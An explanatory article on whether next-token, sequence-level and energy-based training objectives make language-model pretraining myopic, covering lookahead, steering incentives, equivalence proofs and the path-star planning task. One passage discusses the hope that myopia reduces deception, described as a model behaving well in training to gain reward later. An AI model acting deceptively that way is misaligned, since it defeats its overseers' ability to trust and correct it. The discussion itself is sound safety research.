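# Whether multi-token, sequence-level and non-autoregressive objectives make pretraining less myopic

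## What does it mean to call pretraining myopic?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network by running it on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting it to better predict the next word or fragment. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) attribute most of what such models learn about language and the world to pretraining.

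Critics call pretraining myopic, or short-sighted, because each guess concerns only the next piece of text. Several research groups have proposed training objectives that cover more text at once, such as the next few words, a whole answer, or a passage with words masked out. Whether these make pretraining less myopic depends on what the word means. *Myopia*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines it broadly as putting immediate outcomes first and disregarding later ones. Applied to a language model, that definition covers at least three separate claims, and not all of them are true of ordinary pretraining.

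### How next-token training works

Next-token prediction (NTP) trains a model to give high probability to each token of a text, given all the tokens before it. A token is a piece of text about a word long. The LessWrong post *next token prediction is a misleading term* (2026) gives the example of cutting "The cat sat on the mat" into training pairs, such as "The" with the answer "cat" and "The cat" with the answer "sat". For each pair, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the trainer adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the right answer.

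The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i).$$

Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions. In next-token prediction, the correct distribution assigns 1 to the word that actually came next and 0 to every other word, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53.

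The tokens to the right of the bar always come from the real text. If the model reads "The cat" and puts most of its probability on "ran", the next training pair still begins "The cat sat". Supplying the true earlier tokens as context, regardless of what the model would have written, is called teacher forcing. It lets a trainer process every position of a text in parallel. It also means that the model's output never becomes its input during training, a fact that much of the argument about myopia depends on.

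During generation, unlike in training, the model's outputs affect its later inputs. The model picks a token from its predicted distribution, appends that token to the text, and runs again on the longer text. A model that generates text this way, one token at a time from left to right with each token conditioned on those before it, is called autoregressive.

Inside the network, most current models use an architecture called the transformer. At each position, each layer computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers. The last layer's hidden state yields the prediction for the next token. Later positions can also read from the earlier layers' work at this position, through a mechanism called attention, so the same numbers serve both as a prediction in progress and as notes for later. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, separate the two jobs in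 the gradient, the set of derivatives that determines how training changes each parameter. Write $\theta_i$ for the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$. Then

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big).$$

The term $\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i$ improves the prediction made at position $i$. The sum improves what position $i$ computes for later predictions. So although each loss term concerns one token, training shapes the computation at every position to help predict the rest of the text. For this reason, *next token prediction is a misleading term* criticizes the phrase for suggesting last-minute computation.

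### Lookahead, trade-offs and steering

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer janus, gives the best taxonomy of what "myopic" can mean for pretraining. It appeared on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical safety research.

Lookahead is computation about later tokens that a model performs before it outputs the current one. A model with no lookahead at all has what janus calls cognitive myopia. Next-token training discourages this kind of myopia, because the loss rewards lookahead when it helps predict the current token. In the record of a chess game, for example, a good player's next move depends on the replies several moves later, so a model that works out those replies will predict the move better.

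A model makes a cross-token trade-off when, because its capacity is limited, it gives up some accuracy on the current token to predict later tokens better. A model that never does this has value myopia, or prediction myopia, in janus's terms. Janus argues that ordinary transformers are not myopic in this way either, because gradients flow back through attention from later losses. In the post's example, models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as its name appears, although the next word is almost certainly "is" and can be predicted without them. Readers asked whether this would still reduce accuracy on the current token if capacity were unlimited, and the answer in the comments was no. The trade-off exists only where the same limited computation has to serve several predictions.

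How large is it? Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, gave the idea a formal definition and measured it. Parameters $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta),$$

where the last argument is the setting in use at position $i$ and the others are the settings at earlier positions. In words: hold the past computation fixed, and the model is already the best it can be at the present prediction. To train such a model, they blocked the gradients that run from each loss back to earlier positions, which deletes the sum over $j>i$ above.

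A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained that way reached a loss of 3.40, against 3.28 for the ordinary version, so deliberate preparation for later tokens, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, lowered the loss by 0.12. A model with no access to earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33. Most of what later positions gain from earlier ones therefore comes from features that are computed for the present prediction and happen to help later too, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs. In another run, they gave a second network the past hidden states from the frozen ordinary model and trained it only on the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26. The 0.02 difference from the ordinary model is the study's closest measure of how much accuracy the ordinary model gives up on the current prediction to help later ones.

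These small numbers come from a small model, and two other results in the same study suggest that the effect can be larger. On an artificial task that required a model to combine sines of its last ten inputs, the ordinary transformer learned to compute each sine as the input arrived, while the myopic one did little better than always answering zero. Myopic training also hurt performance more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, though those runs started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary pretraining.

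Monea and colleagues gave the two jobs separate hidden states. Their models, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, reached a lower loss than standard transformers at every size, by 0.042 at the smallest and 0.068 at the largest. Much of that improvement came from extra computation, since a control with the same extra step but no separation achieved 0.048 of the 0.068. The remaining difference, about 0.02 at every size, is the better estimate of how much the loss rises when one hidden state does both jobs, so the jobs do seem to compete, but fairly modestly.

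Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that preparation for later tokens is distinct from lookahead. They removed individual features from Gemma 2, a Google language model, and recorded whether the removal changed mainly the next prediction or mainly the ones after it. Then they trained a linear readout to predict tokens up to five places further on from a single hidden state. The features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less to that readout than the features used to predict the next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs are the source of lookahead. They measured only the finished model, so the result cannot settle how the features arose in training, but it is enough to show that lookahead is not evidence of a trade-off.

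This leaves the steering incentive, which is a reward in training for choosing an output because of its effect on what comes later. Training with no such reward is consequence-blind. Ordinary pretraining on human text is consequence-blind because the targets were fixed before the model produced anything. A commenter on janus's post illustrates this with a system in which one part must output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and a weaker part must then output the eleventh, 89, which is too hard for it to compute from scratch. The stronger part could help by writing 55.0000000000034, hiding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that the weaker part need only add. Next-token training will never teach this trick, because under teacher forcing the weaker part receives the true 55 from the data, and the extra decimals only make the first answer wrong. A trade-off between the two answers can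 still exist without a steering incentive, because if both parts share a component with limited capacity, that component will divide its capacity between them.

Consequence-blind training puts few limits on a model's behaviour. People plan and manipulate, so a model that imitates their writing will produce text in which characters plan and manipulate. Training is also less clearly consequence-blind when the training text includes the model's own earlier output. *testing for consequence blindness in llms using the hi ads* (2023), another LessWrong post, raises the more speculative worry that a model could acquire goals of its own from training that never rewarded them.

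### "A" or "an"

An argument in the comments on a December 2022 LessWrong post about whether fine-tuned models steer away from toxic continuations shows how easily these meanings are confused. One commenter pointed out that after "This object is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of a word that has not appeared yet. A model that made no guess at that word could do no better than rely on the overall frequency of the two articles.

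The commenter tested this on GPT-3. When the prompt described a fierce orange predator from India, the model favoured "a", as in "a tiger". When it described a clever orange ape from Indonesia, the model split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and continued with "orangutan" after either one. The commenter attributed the near tie to the many published texts containing "a orangutan", and acknowledged that the two prompts differed in too many words for a clean test. Still, the results seemed to show that GPT-3 was modelling tokens beyond the next one and was therefore not myopic.

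The post accepts that a model can guess "orangutan" in order to get "an" right, but doesn't count this as non-myopic. It defines a myopic model as one that generates each token using whatever it has learned to reduce the loss on that token alone. A non-myopic model can compromise on the current token to do better over several. Guessing "orangutan" to predict "an" involves no compromise. The model would be non-myopic if it accepted a worse score on "an" in order to do better on "orangutan".

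Suppose that in the training text, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "a clerk" 10%. The best prediction for the article puts 0.7 on "an", and making it requires lookahead, meaning some idea of which nouns might follow. If the model began recalling "accountant" at "records" and predicted "is" less accurately as a result, that would be a cross-token trade-off. A model with a steering incentive would have a reason to raise "an" above 0.7 to make its own next prediction easier, because "an" makes the noun certain while "a" leaves two candidates. Under next-token training, raising it to 0.9 increases the average loss on the article from 0.61 to 0.76 and doesn't reduce the loss on the noun, because with teacher forcing the model predicts the noun from the article in the actual text.

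*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) has since run the experiment properly on five open Qwen-3 models, using the accountant prompt among others. The two smallest models always answered "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Hanna and Ameisen found features in the models that represented the coming noun and were active before the article. Setting those features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many failures, with almost no effect on cases where "a" was correct. The models had been through instruction tuning as well as pretraining, so the result does not isolate what pretraining alone produces, but it does establish the lookahead beyond reasonable doubt. Hanna and Ameisen call it planning, though all their measurements are compatible with calling the model myopic in the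 2022 post's sense.

Some researchers hoped that myopia would make deception less likely. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) suggests that one way to view deception is "as sacrificing reward now for reward later", so a system indifferent to later outcomes seemed less likely to behave well in training to get something afterwards. The post also lists ways this hope could fail, and warns that myopic training need not produce a myopic system.

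Guessing a noun in order to choose an article doesn't weaken that hope, but a reward for shaping later text would. For any proposed replacement for next-token prediction, we should therefore ask separately whether it changes how far ahead a model computes and whether it changes what the model is rewarded for.

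## Does a sequence-level objective ask for more than next-token prediction?

Scoring a model on whole texts instead of token by token does not make training less myopic if the score is the probability the model gives to the text, because the two losses are the same.

### One loss, written two ways

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a sequence into one factor per token:

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

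This is an identity, so it holds for every distribution over sequences, including those in which early tokens depend heavily on much later ones. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, derives it by repeatedly splitting off the last token and calls the result "the heart of next-token prediction".

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum. With the per-token losses $\ell_i$ and the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ defined earlier,

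$$-\log p(x_2, \ldots, x_T \mid x_1) = \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \ell_i = (T-1)\,\mathcal{L}.$$

The left side is the negative log-likelihood of all the text after the first token, and the right side is the summed next-token loss. In the accountant example, the phrase "a bookkeeper" has probability 0.2, so a model that scores the phrase as a unit has a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61. A next-token model has losses of 1.20 on "a" and 0.41 on "bookkeeper", which also add up to 1.61.

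Whole-sequence likelihood therefore also gives the model no incentive to steer. Raising the probability of "an" from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the expected loss by the same 0.15 when the whole phrase is scored.

The chain rule also works in reverse. Given the probabilities of all complete sequences, we can add up those that share a prefix to get the probability of that prefix. Dividing the probability of a prefix extended by one token by the probability of the original prefix then gives a next-token probability. Each distribution over sequences therefore corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions. The sum makes each next-token probability depend on what could come later, and it is also the source of the difficulties.

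### Energy-based models

Some researchers have tried to model the sequence directly. An energy-based model gives each complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, and turns the scores into probabilities by normalising over all possible answers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp R(x,y')}.$$

The energy is the negative of the score, so likely texts have low energy. This approach is attractive because the network can read the finished text in both directions before scoring it. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) hoped this would make long passages more coherent. They thought autoregressive models lacked this coherence because such models pick one token at a time without looking ahead.

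The drawback is the denominator, called the partition function. With the vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens that Deng and colleagues used, it is a sum of about $10^{188}$ terms. The same sum appears in training. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2022) explains that the gradient of the likelihood has two parts. One lowers the energy of real texts, and the other raises the energy of texts drawn from the model. Drawing those texts is hard because samplers that follow a gradient do not work on discrete tokens, and Gibbs sampling, which redraws one position at a time, has to run the network for every word in the vocabulary at every position.

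Deng and colleagues got around this by starting from an ordinary language model $P_{LM}$, keeping it fixed, and training an energy function $E$ to correct it:

$$P(x) \propto P_{LM}(x)\,\exp(-E(x)).$$

They called this a residual energy-based model. To train $E$, they had the language model write continuations and trained a classifier to tell them from the real ones, a method called noise-contrastive estimation. With enough data and capacity, the best $E(x)$ is $\log P_{LM}(x) - \log P_{data}(x)$. If the language model matched the data, this correction would be zero everywhere, so the method can help only to the extent that next-token training has fallen short of its optimum. To generate text, they drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and sampled one with probability proportional to $\exp(-E)$.

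Deng and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, on news articles. An ordinary 24-layer model with 408 million parameters reached 13.92. A residual model of about the same total size, with an energy network that read in both directions, did better, reaching an estimated 12.4. Human judges preferred the residual model's continuations for 56% of the prompts.

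But the sequence-level loss does not seem to explain most of the improvement. When the energy network could read only from left to right, perplexity was 13.8, barely better than the ordinary model's, and the left-to-right version tied with a 12-layer ordinary model in the human comparison. On a smaller corpus of books, its perplexity advantage ranged from nothing to about 0.8. The large improvement on news came from letting the network see both sides of each word, although the two-way networks also started from a different kind of pretraining. The improvement over the base model also shrank over the course of the continuation, as one would expect if the benefit comes from examining possible futures.

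Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, tried residual models on three other datasets and found small but statistically significant improvements in every setting. When they trained energy-based models without an underlying language model, these did worse than comparable next-token models. They could not tell whether the architecture, the training method or the optimisation was the cause. Wang and colleagues used no second network and instead computed an energy from the language model's own output scores. They trained partly on text the model had generated, and reported improvements in language modelling and translation.

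### How a next-token score contains the future

What would an ordinary autoregressive model have to compute in order to match an energy-based one exactly? Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, answered this with a formula. Suppose the score of a sequence is a sum of terms $r(s,y)$, one for each token $y$ added to a prefix $s$. (If only complete texts have scores, the last term can carry the whole score and the others can be zero.) An autoregressive model has its own score $q(s,y)$ for each possible next token, and converts these to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Write the logarithm of that total as

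$$V(s) = \log \sum_{y} \exp q(s,y).$$

The two models then give every sequence the same probability if

$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s+y),$$

where $s+y$ is the prefix with $y$ appended, and $V$ drops out when $y$ ends the text. The term $r$ scores the token itself. The term $V(s+y)$ summarises everything that could follow it. Since $q$ at one prefix depends on $V$ at the next, the calculation starts at the ends of the texts and works backwards.

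Take a language with only five possible texts. One starts with token A, which has a single continuation. The other four start with token B, which has four continuations. All five score equally, so set every $r$ to zero. After A, $V = \ln 1 = 0$. After B, $V = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The first-token scores are therefore 0 for A and $\ln 4$ for B, and the probabilities are

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1+4} = \frac{1}{5}, \qquad p(B) = \frac{4}{1+4} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

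The first prediction has to reflect how many texts begin with each token. A model that used only $r$ could not distinguish A from B and would give each a probability of 1/2. The text beginning with A would then have probability 1/2 and the others 1/8 each, when all five should have 1/5. Next-token training already penalises this mistake. The average loss on the first token would be 0.69 when it could be 0.50, and this difference of 0.19 accounts for the entire difference in sequence loss, 1.80 against 1.61.

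$V$ depends on how good the futures are as well as how many there are. If the text beginning with A scored $\ln 4$ higher than the others, the two first tokens would be equally likely.

Training the model doesn't require listing the five texts, because four fifths of the training data begin with B and the model can learn that proportion directly. Blondel and colleagues make the general point that a model trained on data never has to convert $r$ to $q$ explicitly. However, a long prefix seldom occurs twice, and for a prefix it has never seen, the network has to work out $V$ from the regularities it has learned.

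The plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* puts the result more strongly, describing a perfect next-word predictor as acting as if it had planned its entire response in advance. That is true of the probabilities, but "planned" suggests that the model has chosen a response, which the mathematics doesn't require. A model that gives B a probability of 4/5 has accounted for four possible continuations without choosing one.

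Even with perfect next-token probabilities, a program can fail to find the most probable text. Suppose that the text beginning with A has probability 0.24 and the other four, which begin with B, have 0.19 each. A program that always picks the most likely next token will start with B, at 0.76, and miss the most probable text. This is a weakness of greedy selection, although Wang and colleagues count it among the weaknesses of autoregressive generation. Drawing tokens at random from the same probabilities produces all five texts in the right proportions. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) formalizes the distinction between computing next-token probabilities, which can be quick, and finding the most probable complete sequence, which can still be hard.

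### The link to reinforcement learning

The formula for $q$ is a case of the soft Bellman equation, from a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent maximises its reward plus the randomness, or entropy, of its choices. In that setting the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to:

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(s')].$$

For text, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Appending a token always leads to the same new prefix, so the expectation disappears. Later rewards count in full, so the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. Solving the equation generally takes repeated approximation, but here a single backward pass is enough because no prefix can recur within a text.

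The vocabulary is easy to misread because, in pretraining, $r$ only describes which human texts are probable, and no one rewards the model for bringing about a preferred state. Fine-tuning against a reward, by contrast, commonly maximises the expected reward of the model's own outputs, with a penalty for straying from a reference model. The ideal solution is again an energy-based model. Whether losses computed on a model's own samples create a steering incentive is a separate question from the one about likelihood.

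### The same minimum

Blondel and colleagues used the mapping to prove that both kinds of model have the same minimum loss, whatever the distribution of the data. Teacher forcing is therefore optimal, provided that the model can represent any function and training finds the best one. They argue that the planning failures seen in practice with next-token training come from difficulty in reaching that minimum, not from the objective, as other researchers have claimed.

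They also bounded the damage when a model's scores are slightly wrong. If $q^\star$ are the ideal scores and $q$ the actual ones, the two distributions over sequences of up to $T$ tokens satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL} \le 2T \max_{s,y} |q^\star(s,y) - q(s,y)|,$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they agree. If every score is within 0.01 of the ideal, the divergence is at most 0.8 for a 40-token answer and at most 20 for a 1,000-token one. This is a worst case. The divergence can be close to zero while some scores are far off, and this happened in their experiments when nearly all the probability sat on one sequence.

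Blondel and colleagues experimented on languages small enough to compute every sum exactly. One had eight tokens and texts of length four, giving 4,096 sequences, and the other had four tokens and texts of length eight, giving 65,536. They trained a left-to-right transformer with the next-token loss and a bidirectional one as an energy-based model, in sizes of about 3,600 and 77,000 parameters. Both reached the same loss. Their loss curves also stayed close throughout training, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

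I would not infer much about real language models from the matching curves, because real models cannot list all their possible texts. The data also left out the case in which left-to-right prediction should struggle most, where texts follow a rule that is easy to check at the end but hard to satisfy from the beginning. Blondel and colleagues gave the sequences probabilities from a long-tailed distribution or from random numbers, and neither produces such texts.

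### What the equivalence leaves out

The proof treats $q$ and $r$ as unrestricted functions, in effect as tables with an entry for every combination of prefix and token. Converting next-token scores into sequence scores takes about $N \times T$ steps for a vocabulary of $N$ tokens and texts of length $T$, while the reverse conversion takes about $N^T$. With the vocabulary and length that Deng and colleagues used, the first takes about two million steps and the second about $10^{188}$.

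A real left-to-right model also has to estimate the combined value of every possible ending from the prefix alone, whereas an energy-based model scores a finished text. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this added burden. They cite a theorem that some left-to-right transformer comes as close to the ideal scores as we like, but the theorem requires the network's internal vectors to grow with the vocabulary and doesn't guarantee that training will find that transformer.

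How hard it is to compute a sequence-level probability depends on the distribution. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the simple example of the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". With an autoregressive model, you would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that end that way. If every token were independent, you would need only the distribution at the last position, but such a model would write nonsense.

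Checking the prefix can sometimes replace searching through possible continuations. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) considers models built from a class of logical formulas that sort strings into allowed and forbidden. If a formula in the class recognises the complete allowed strings, another formula in the class recognises the prefixes that can still be extended to an allowed string. A left-to-right generator that permits only tokens leading to such prefixes therefore produces exactly the allowed strings.

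*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives another case where probabilities are easy to compute, this time because the texts are in order. A sampler turns random $\ell$-bit strings, called seeds, into texts so that all the seeds for texts with a given prefix form one unbroken interval. The probability of the prefix is the number of seeds in that interval divided by $2^\ell$. An earlier method estimated each next-token probability from the change in a text's compressed length, which risked adding a fixed error at every token. Using one distribution over complete outputs adds the error only once.

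### Distributions that are easy to score and hard to predict

Lin and colleagues showed that no such shortcut exists in general. Their example uses the satisfiability problem. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and an assignment satisfies the formula if it makes the whole formula true. Checking an assignment is quick, but finding one that satisfies the formula is, as far as anyone knows, slow in the worst case. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) points out that the classical algorithms use backtracking search, an exhaustive form of lookahead.

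Scoring a finished text is easy in a language where every text is a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, written as ones and zeros. For formulas in a standard form, Lin and colleagues describe a small recurrent network that does this, with one unit for each possible clause. Reading a clause switches its unit on, and reading a value that satisfies the clause switches it off. If any unit is still on at the end, the text scores zero.

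Predicting the first digit after the formula is harder. Lin and colleagues take any formula $\varphi$ and build a new one, $\varphi'$, with one extra variable at the front. The solutions of $\varphi'$ are the all-zeros string and every string made of a 1 followed by a solution of $\varphi$. In their language, all the solutions of a formula are equally likely, so if $\varphi$ has four solutions, the correct probability of a 1 is 4/5. This is the same as the five-sequence example, except that the model is not given the number of possible continuations. If $\varphi$ has no solution, the probability of a 1 is zero, so a model that could reliably tell zero from non-zero would solve the satisfiability problem.

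Under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no autoregressive model can fit this language if its size and its computation per token grow only polynomially with the length of the text. More training data or training computation does not help. Lin and colleagues extended the result to approximation, showing that for some distributions it is too hard even to get the non-zero probabilities right to within a constant factor. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about filtering an efficient autoregressive model by discarding every output that fails some quick test. If P ≠ NP, there are models and tests for which no efficient autoregressive model produces exactly the outputs that remain.

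Energy-based models escape this limit by giving up quick sampling. Lin and colleagues compare four families of model by what each gives up:

| Type of model | Moderate size | Quick to score a text | Quick to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autoregressive with hidden intermediate text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

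The third row is relevant to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Intermediate text gives the model more computation before it produces the first token of the answer, and Lin and colleagues proved that this makes the model more powerful. The text has to come before the answer, because hidden text placed after it adds no power.

It is unclear how often ordinary writing resembles the satisfiability language. Lin and colleagues argue that logical coherence raises problems of this kind, but their theorems concern the worst case, and they leave open whether most easily checked languages are affected. People can produce such text without solving a hard problem by choosing the assignment first and then writing a formula that it satisfies, much as a novelist can decide on the murderer before writing chapter one. A model that predicts the text from left to right sees the formula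 first and has to work out the assignment.

Sequence-level likelihood still has the same target as next-token prediction. Lin and colleagues' language has one correct distribution, and both losses are lowest when the model matches it. If a model trained on whole-sequence likelihood looks further ahead than one trained on next tokens, the cause must be better optimisation, a network with more capacity, more computation before committing to a token, or different training data.

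## Why does next-token training fail on a simple path-finding task?

In Lin and colleagues' satisfiability language, no efficient left-to-right model can reliably compute the first token of the answer. But a token can also be easy to compute and hard to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The task takes only a few lookups to solve, yet the models they trained by next-token prediction did no better than guessing. They attributed the failure to teacher forcing. Later researchers have reproduced the failure, disputed that explanation, and found several ways to make next-token models succeed.

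### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a central node with several arms of equal length, each a chain of numbered nodes. The model has to find the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Here is a small example:

```
           40 →  7 → 31
         ↗
      12 → 25 → 66 → 18
         ↘
           53 →  9 → 84
```

The model never sees the drawing. It reads the edges in random order, then a query, and has to write the path:

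- **Edges:** 66→18, 12→53, 7→31, 12→25, 9→84, 40→7, 12→40, 53→9, 25→66
- **Query:** from 12 to 18
- **Answer:** 12, 25, 66, 18

Three edges leave node 12, leading to nodes 40, 25 and 53. The first step requires search because nothing about these nodes by themselves shows which one leads to 18. The later steps don't, because each later node has only one edge leading onwards.

Working backwards from the goal removes even that choice. The only edge ending in 18 starts at 66, the only edge ending in 66 starts at 25, and the only edge ending in 25 starts at the centre, so the first step is 25. A model that writes from left to right has to work this out before it outputs 25, so the first step tests lookahead. Every graph has new random numbers, so the model cannot memorise the route. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of hidden planning, uses the same kind of graph because the experimenter can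 control exactly how many steps of planning it requires.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Teacher forcing gives the model 25 as input while it learns to predict 66, so it can look for the edge that starts with 25 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

The cheat gives correct predictions, and it keeps working during generation if the first node is right. But it does harm during training because the model no longer has to learn to work backwards from the goal to predict the later nodes. Without the cheat, the model could learn this from the later nodes, which take fewer lookups than the first. Finding 66 from the goal takes one backward lookup, and finding 25 takes that same lookup plus one more. With the cheat, the model predicts 66 perfectly without learning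 any backward lookup, so it can learn the search only from predicting the first node.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this single token is too hard to learn from. They picture the learner building a chain of operations, one for each lookup, from a set of candidates such as "find this number in the list and copy the number just before it". If any operation is wrong, the chain ends at an unrelated node. A chain with one mistake therefore scores no better than one that is all mistakes, and the loss doesn't reflect partial progress. With ten candidate operations, there are 10,000 possible chains of four lookups and ten billion chains of ten. They acknowledge a gap in this argument, which is that all the lookups are the same operation, so a learner inclined to reuse one operation would have only ten chains to try.

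The next-token loss is still lower for a model that searches than for one that has learned only the cheat. On new graphs like the example, the cheating model has to split its first prediction equally among three nodes, for a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, while the searching model has a loss of zero. This fits Blondel and colleagues' proof that teacher forcing has the right minimum. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training does not reach that minimum.

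### Guessing at the first step

The experiments used three models, each trained on 200,000 graphs and tested on new graphs of the same shape. Node numbers were drawn from 100 possibilities. One model was GPT-2 Large, already pretrained on text. The other two, a small transformer and a small Mamba (a recurrent network without attention), were trained from scratch. The loss covered only the answer, not the edges or the query. Training usually continued until the models fitted every training example.

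The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy on new graphs, in per cent. "Nodes per path" includes the centre.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Random guess | Normal order | First node only | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 |

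In the normal order, the model was right about as often as random guessing. The two smaller models gave similar results, except on graphs with 20 arms, where they scored zero in both the normal and reversed orders. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports the same pattern for a next-token baseline, which fitted its training graphs but stayed at chance on new ones.

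To check that the models were using the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first node. The models followed the arm from that node to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The 20-arm graphs, which the models struggled to fit, were again the exception.

The reversed column gives the results when the model writes the answer as 18, 66, 25, 12. Every step is then a single lookup, and the same network learns the task almost perfectly from the same number of graphs. So 200,000 examples are enough to teach the models to find and copy edges. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried teacherless training, which hides the earlier answer tokens during training, and it worked for some models and graphs.

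The "first node only" column comes from a test in which the model had to output only the first node, so there were no later nodes to cheat on. The model still did no better than guessing. The first node is therefore hard to learn even without the cheat, which rules out the idea that the cheat actively interferes with learning it, for example by leading the network into a bad configuration that it cannot leave.

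This failure is different from the compounding of errors during generation, a more familiar criticism of autoregressive models. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens. That criticism assumes that the model predicts each next token well and only occasionally makes a mistake. On path-star, the model goes wrong at the first step and then follows the wrong arm almost without error. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, the small transformer's accuracy barely fell even on paths of length 40.

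The remedies also differ. A program that checks a model's output and backtracks can correct the errors of a model that rarely makes them. It could also solve path-star by trying one arm after another until it reached the goal, but then the program would be doing the search instead of the model.

### Adding easier problems

The first node appears to be hard to learn even without the cheat. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure, the success with reversed answers and the failure on the first node alone, using a smaller transformer and two million graphs. Frydenlund also proved that a left-to-right transformer can represent the solution, so the difficulty must be in learning it.

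Overfitting is part of the problem. Even with two arms and five nodes per path, there are more than $10^{18}$ ways to number the nodes and choose the goal, so a realistic training set will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals. The model can then fit the first node by memorising accidental patterns in the numbers, and never learn that the answer depends on the goal. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other goals, which reduced the overfitting, but the left-to-right models still failed on shuffled edges. Some runs with teacher forcing succeeded using an encoder-decoder, which reads the graph in both directions before it writes the path from left to right. Teacher forcing alone therefore does not guarantee failure.

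The order of the edges matters too. In the example, 66→18 comes first in the list and 25→66 comes last. When a left-to-right transformer processes 66→18, it doesn't yet have access to the edge leading to 66. It needs one rule for connecting an edge to earlier edges and another for connecting it to later ones. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), left-to-right models could learn the task when each arm's edges appeared in order from the centre outwards, even with edges from other arms in between.

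For the 2025 experiments, Frydenlund drew new graphs throughout training, up to 100 million of them, which removes any benefit from memorising. The fully shuffled task still defeated the models, even with nine nodes. Several changes then made it learnable:

- **Varying the query.** The query named a random node on the correct arm instead of always naming the last one. In the example, naming 25 gives away the first step, naming 66 leaves one lookup, and naming 18 leaves two.
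- **Varying the length.** The training data mixed longer and shorter arms, so the model saw some graphs in which the goal was close to the centre.
- **Corrupting the answer.** Training hid or replaced some of the earlier answer tokens. If the model cannot see 25, it can learn to find 66 by working back from the goal.
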